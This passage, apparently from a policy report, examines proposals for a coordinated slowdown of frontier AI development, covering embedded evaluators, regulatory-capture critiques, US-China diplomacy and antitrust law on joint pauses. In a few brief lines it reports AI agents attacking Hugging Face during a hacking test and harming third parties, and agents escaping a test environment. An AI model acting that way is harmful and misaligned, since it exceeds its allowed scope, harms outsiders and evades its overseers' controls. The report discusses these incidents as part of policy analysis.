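OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also between a ninth and a quarter of his estimate of the American lead over China, though it is short compared with the year or two he thinks would matter.

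The delay may also slow Anthropic by less than six weeks. Kaplan's figures show that a company can make a model much more capable without new pretraining, and Anthropic can still apply reinforcement learning to the models it has. It could also spend the extra weeks improving the run's design. The delay is useful mainly if the security and alignment work gets done, and the number of staff transferred is a better sign of that than the date in January.

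Neither company's claims are easy to verify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its private code. OpenAI also complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

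Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this. Altman promised them on the day Amodei's first essay appeared, and Anthropic has begun working with some. METR's report on Anthropic shows that embedded evaluators can discover things outsiders can't, and that the company can stop them from publishing the evidence. thezvi thinks both companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, because full access is expensive, inconvenient and a threat to their intellectual property. thezvi's *AI #195* describes OpenAI's evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

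The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but the state employs those supervisors and can punish a bank that obstructs them. Dave Karpf, in Tech Policy Press' *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), instead compares the plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He expects evaluators to earn far less than the employees they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at the company. A law that made access compulsory, as Amodei now proposes, would answer part of this objection, and it would answer more if a public agency chose and paid the evaluators.

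### Support from rivals and suspicion from critics

Elon Musk responded to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right" (Singh 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of them said how much slower development should be, and Sinha remarks that such endorsements require nothing of the people who make them. In August, Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had each telephoned the president to oppose a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs.

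No account of these events mentions Google announcing a comparable delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei and Altman both want common rules because rivals might otherwise carry on like this.

Critics think those rules would favor the companies proposing them. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone its public share sale in November. He says Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making its existing tests compulsory for everyone. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, and that nobody has explained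 how to keep the regulators trustworthy. Sinha says that requiring certificates for certain capabilities could keep companies in the same ranking they held when the rule began.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the rules would work. A limit at the frontier lets followers catch up, which an incumbent would hardly want. Compulsory audits and tests could favor incumbents because they cost a small company a larger share of its income, though Amodei would exempt companies below the frontier. Sinha also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which suggests that the company has not captured the government.

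David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the two leading companies don't need permission to slow down and that their legal liability already gives them a reason to prevent misaligned behaviour. Sinha replied that liability applies only after the damage is done, and that nobody could insure against a catastrophe. Competition for customers gives even less protection, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed people who were not OpenAI's customers.

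### Beijing and Washington

Chinese state media rejected the first essay within days. Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI* called it a "Cold War playbook" because Amodei would first cut China off from chips and then offer to negotiate. In the United States, Shultz similarly argues that Amodei inflames relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. The two parts of the plan do conflict, because chip controls let America slow down alone for longer but make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown is more than a way to keep it behind.

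Even without that quarrel, China has less reason to agree. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan explains that Chinese companies have too little compute to expect runaway self-improvement soon, and that officials worry more about political unrest, deepfakes and harm to children. China is trying to speed up to close its gap with the United States. Chan sees more room for cooperation on cyberattacks and runaway systems, which both governments fear. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps China permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade to secure a mutual deal. Amodei's lower levels therefore look much more attainable than a speed limit. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

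Donald Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Yet by the start of October he had invited the heads of the main technology companies to lunch at the White House, where they signed an accord on AI safety. It encouraged them to meet and agree on safety standards and to let evaluators work inside their companies. According to thezvi, the accord is "morally binding", so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a fine.

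## Whether a joint slowdown would be an illegal cartel

The White House encouraged rival AI companies to agree on safety standards, but such agreements between competitors are suspect under competition law (called antitrust law in the US). A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they produce. Their customers then pay more or get less, because no member has to fear a better offer from another. Frontier developers who agreed to slow down would limit how fast their products improve, so a court might call them a cartel even if they all wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

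Good motives do little to reassure judges, because companies can benefit from restraint whether or not the danger is real. In Katja Grace's arms-race game, both players gain from an agreement not to build even when there is no risk of destruction. A court can't tell from such an agreement whether two AI companies fear extinction or want to spend less on training. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, favours the second explanation. It argues that the race keeps the companies unprofitable, and that a joint slowdown would let them cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

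### The American and European tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two tests judges use.

Some agreements, including price-fixing, bid-rigging and bare limits on output, are illegal "per se", which means that good reasons for making them are no defence. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", considering what the agreement does, why the companies made it, and whether its benefits to competition outweigh its harm. A limit on development would be more likely to be judged under the rule of reason if it were a necessary part of a useful joint project, such as a shared testing programme.

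Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not argue that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could argue that a pause improves quality because a model that escapes its test environment is a bad product, but this is much the same argument that the engineers made about their own work.

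Customers who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A cautious company may therefore avoid even an agreement it could probably defend in court.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. An agreement to delay technical progress would be hard to fit within that exception.

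In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. They had not fixed prices. AI developers would be holding back a danger rather than a technology that protects people, but the case shows that rivals can break the law by agreeing on technical development alone. An American antitrust exemption would not protect AI developers in Europe.

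### Coordinated pausing, step by step

A plan from September 2023 helps to show where in a joint pause the legal trouble begins. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that all frontier developers pause some of their work whenever one of them finds that a model is too dangerous. Both worked on the plan at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

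1. **Testing.** Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws, manipulating people or helping to design biological weapons.
2. **Individual pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also holds back similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and does not publish related research.
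3. **Coordinated pause.** Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigation.** The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this scheme delays AI only when there is evidence of danger. But Alaga and Schuett leave out the hardest definitions, namely what result counts as a failure and how alike two models must be before both have to stop. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts might agree much less about a particular threshold.

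OpenAI took roughly the first two steps in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, it paused its reinforcement learning and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. Its rivals had no duty to take the third step, which is the one that raises the antitrust problem. A company may slow its own work whenever it likes, but it needs an understanding with its competitors to slow theirs.

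Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. They discuss legal risk but don't rank the versions by it, so the ratings in the last column are inferred from the American tests.

| Version | Who monitors | Who decides when work resumes | Why a developer might cheat | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Breaking an expectation costs only reputation | Low, if each decides alone |
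| Pausing agreement | The developers themselves | The developers together | Carrying on may earn more than the contractual penalty costs | High |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor | The auditor | It can train a model to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one tested | Moderate |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | It can game the tests, and may expect lenient enforcement | Low |

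The pausing agreement is the version most like a cartel, because competitors would sign a contract to stop work and vote on when to start again. It would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a company could earn an extra $2 billion by secretly continuing work, and the others had a 40% chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.4) to make cheating unprofitable on average. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue, but they doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement.

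They imagine that developers could avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate contract with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This may be too optimistic, and they say they are not antitrust experts. American courts can find a conspiracy among companies that never speak to each other if each signs the same terms with a middleman on the understanding that its rivals will too. A mutual auditor carries some of the same risk, though less if the auditor sets the tests and decides on its own when a model has failed.

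Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising for the near term, and think governments should eventually make pausing compulsory. An auditor would apply the same tests to every company, which is important because companies could abuse the trigger for a pause. A leading developer might report a false alarm to delay its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

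They also suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Developers could commit to pausing without discussing it first, and warn each other about dangerous capabilities without mentioning their own plans. Developers should also share no commercially sensitive information and not retaliate against companies that stay out.

This advice weakens the pause by removing each company's reason to expect the others to stop. In Grace's game, restraint depends on that expectation when the danger is moderate, so the arrangement with the least legal risk may also be the least stable.

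### Sharing warnings and setting speed limits

Developers can do a good deal together without agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that companies are unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about threats if they do it properly. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covers information such as signs of an attack and methods of defence, but not information about prices, output, costs or strategy.

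Many warnings about AI are similar. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test environment, Anthropic can close the same hole, and neither company has promised to sell less or develop more slowly. The position gets harder to defend as the talks move from dangers to products:

| What developers do together | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Report attacks, security flaws and misuse | Closest to the sharing that the 2014 statement supports |
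| Test models jointly | Probably lawful if well designed, but it depends on the facts |
| Tell each other when they plan to release models | Risky, because release dates are part of competitive strategy |
| Agree to pause when a model passes a capability threshold | Unsettled, and possibly a limit on output |
| Agree on a maximum pace or a maximum amount of training compute | Unsettled, and closest to a bare limit on output |

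Warnings can slow AI without any agreement, since a company that learns about a new danger may delay its own model. The 2014 statement covers the exchange of information that would start a coordinated pause, but not the pause itself. Holland & Knight say a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But under the second promise, no company could be sure that the others would wait.

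### The request for an exemption

Dario Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least allow them by issuing a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such discussions go well beyond warnings about security flaws.

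OpenAI publicly took a different view. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express. He compared this work to safety cooperation between airlines. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

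An antitrust exemption lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Some senators had wanted one before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, before negotiations over it.

Four current and former enforcers responded within a week of the essay, and none of them supported an exemption:

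- **Andrew Ferguson**, chairman of the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors, and compared this to digging a moat. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.
- **Lina Khan**, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, said that existing law could already deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products, and that AI had no exemption from it.
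- **Stanley Woodward**, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to talks. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.
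- **Jonathan Kanter**, who led that division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on safety is already lawful.

These answers are more convincing about safety talks than about a slowdown. Kanter's point that the law already allows cooperation does not help a company that wants to agree with its rivals on a maximum speed of development. Khan's answer relies on laws against bad products, but an AI system that has escaped human control may do irreversible damage before a regulator or court applies them.

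Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption. The most common view, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that existing law could cope but official guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the ruling against the engineers.

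Guidance would give companies less protection than the word "waiver" suggests. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but customers and state governments can still sue. Judges may find official guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme. The Court ruled that tacit approval from officials did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had laid down how companies could get it.

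### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, before there was any agreement on pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite Amodei's essay, his rivals' public support for it on the same day, and the July petition.

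The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). American law generally protects such requests even when companies make them together. But the plaintiffs oppose a private agreement in which rivals decide that competition is too dangerous.

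On the public evidence, the case looks weak. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly point to an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. The companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace without saying how much slower, and both OpenAI and Google released stronger models that autumn. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the case. Even a weak case is a warning, because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before the companies had announced any limit on their pace. No ruling had been reported by early December.

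### What has been decided by December

Congress has passed no antitrust exemption. In late November, its negotiators were still working on the defence bill and hoped to finish it by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The AI measures under discussion, as that article describes them, concern chip exports and model safety rather than antitrust. Several other bills would require audits, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law (Tam, *United States*). There is also no report that the Justice Department has updated its guidance.

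The White House has instead been developing its voluntary accord. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. There is no mention of an antitrust waiver in the White House summary.

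The accord resembles a version of the mutual auditor in which each company has its own auditor. But the reported commitments leave out the crucial third step, which would require companies to pause when another's model fails. The accord therefore carries little antitrust risk, but it also gives the companies no new assurance that their rivals will slow down.

### Whether an exemption would entrench the leaders

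Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, sees Amodei's proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation in their favour. He argues that if AI matters as much as they say, a small group with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for it under an antitrust waiver.

A joint slowdown could hurt competition through what economists call raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this idea to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic has accepted them voluntarily, which puts it at a disadvantage unless the government imposes them on everyone else. Once they are mandatory, they may hurt a smaller rival more than Anthropic. David Sacks makes a similar point in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and tests are fixed costs, so a large company with one family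 of models can absorb them more easily than businesses that build many small custom models.

If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the income of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the income of one that earns $100 million. Amodei's plan to exempt companies below the frontier would spare most small developers this cost, but a newcomer about to reach the frontier would face it just as it became a serious competitor.

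The leading companies have a commercial reason to want limits on the companies behind them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of the leaders' safety concerns are sincere but that cheaper rivals make them vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that models whose weights anyone can download were only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. If the leaders alone paused for six months, they would lose that entire lead to rivals who kept the same pace.

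Extending the limit to the followers would protect the leaders' business. It would also be necessary for safety, because a pause achieves little if others build the same dangerous model four months later. The limit is therefore better judged by whether it also restricts harmless products that compete with the leaders' than by the leaders' motives.

The opposing argument is that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. The July petition referred to intense competitive pressure, and the lawsuit now quotes that passage as evidence of coordination. The argument is too strong for short delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some training for weeks without an exemption. It is much more plausible for a slowdown of a year or two, which would last longer than any company's lead over its competitors.

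Even if the claim is true, an exemption solves only part of the problem, because it allows companies to agree but does not compel any of them to join. A single company that refuses can take the others' customers and pull ahead. Amodei wrote in his second essay that only a law could make every company comply. If regulators set the pace, each company would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with its competitors, so it would not need an exemption. An exemption is most useful as a temporary measure while Congress writes that law, or for details that the companies have to settle among themselves.

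### Supervision, open membership and other safeguards

Critics of a general exemption may still accept supervised talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse but propose a way to structure safety discussions until the government takes the lead.

The United States already has a model for government supervision of agreements among competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor such agreements for national defence, and companies that keep to the terms get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. But those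 companies were trying to deliver more of a product, and it is unclear whether the government could use the same power to slow a product's development.

Supervision by government officials makes it harder for companies to turn a conversation about safety into one about prices or customers. But it works only if the officials understand the evidence and are willing to refuse the companies' requests. They would depend on the developers for much of their information, and could come to see the leading companies' interests as the nation's.

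Open membership addresses Gomez's complaint more directly. Any developer could join on the same terms and help write the standards, so the leading companies could not reserve a certificate for themselves. This is almost entirely good for shared tests and warnings, but more awkward for an agreement on pace. Each new member makes a pause safer but also makes the cartel more complete, because customers are left with one fewer company that is free to move faster. Opening the talks to smaller companies, customers and independent scientists would at least bring in people who do not gain from a slowdown.

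Transparency has a similar drawback. The American Conservative notes that American railways once lobbied for compulsory publication of their rates because it exposed companies that secretly gave discounts. AI developers also need to know whether a rival is breaking a pause, but they don't need to see its prices or product plans. An auditor could report only whether the rival had kept to the limit, and a public agency could check the auditor's work.

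Congress could also limit an exemption to agreements on named activities, such as training above a capability threshold, and leave agreements on prices, wages and customers fully subject to antitrust law. If the exemption expired unless renewed, the companies would have to show regularly that the danger still justified the agreement. Each term would have to be long enough for the safety work, because a company that expected the exemption to lapse in a few months would have a reason to prepare for the race to resume.
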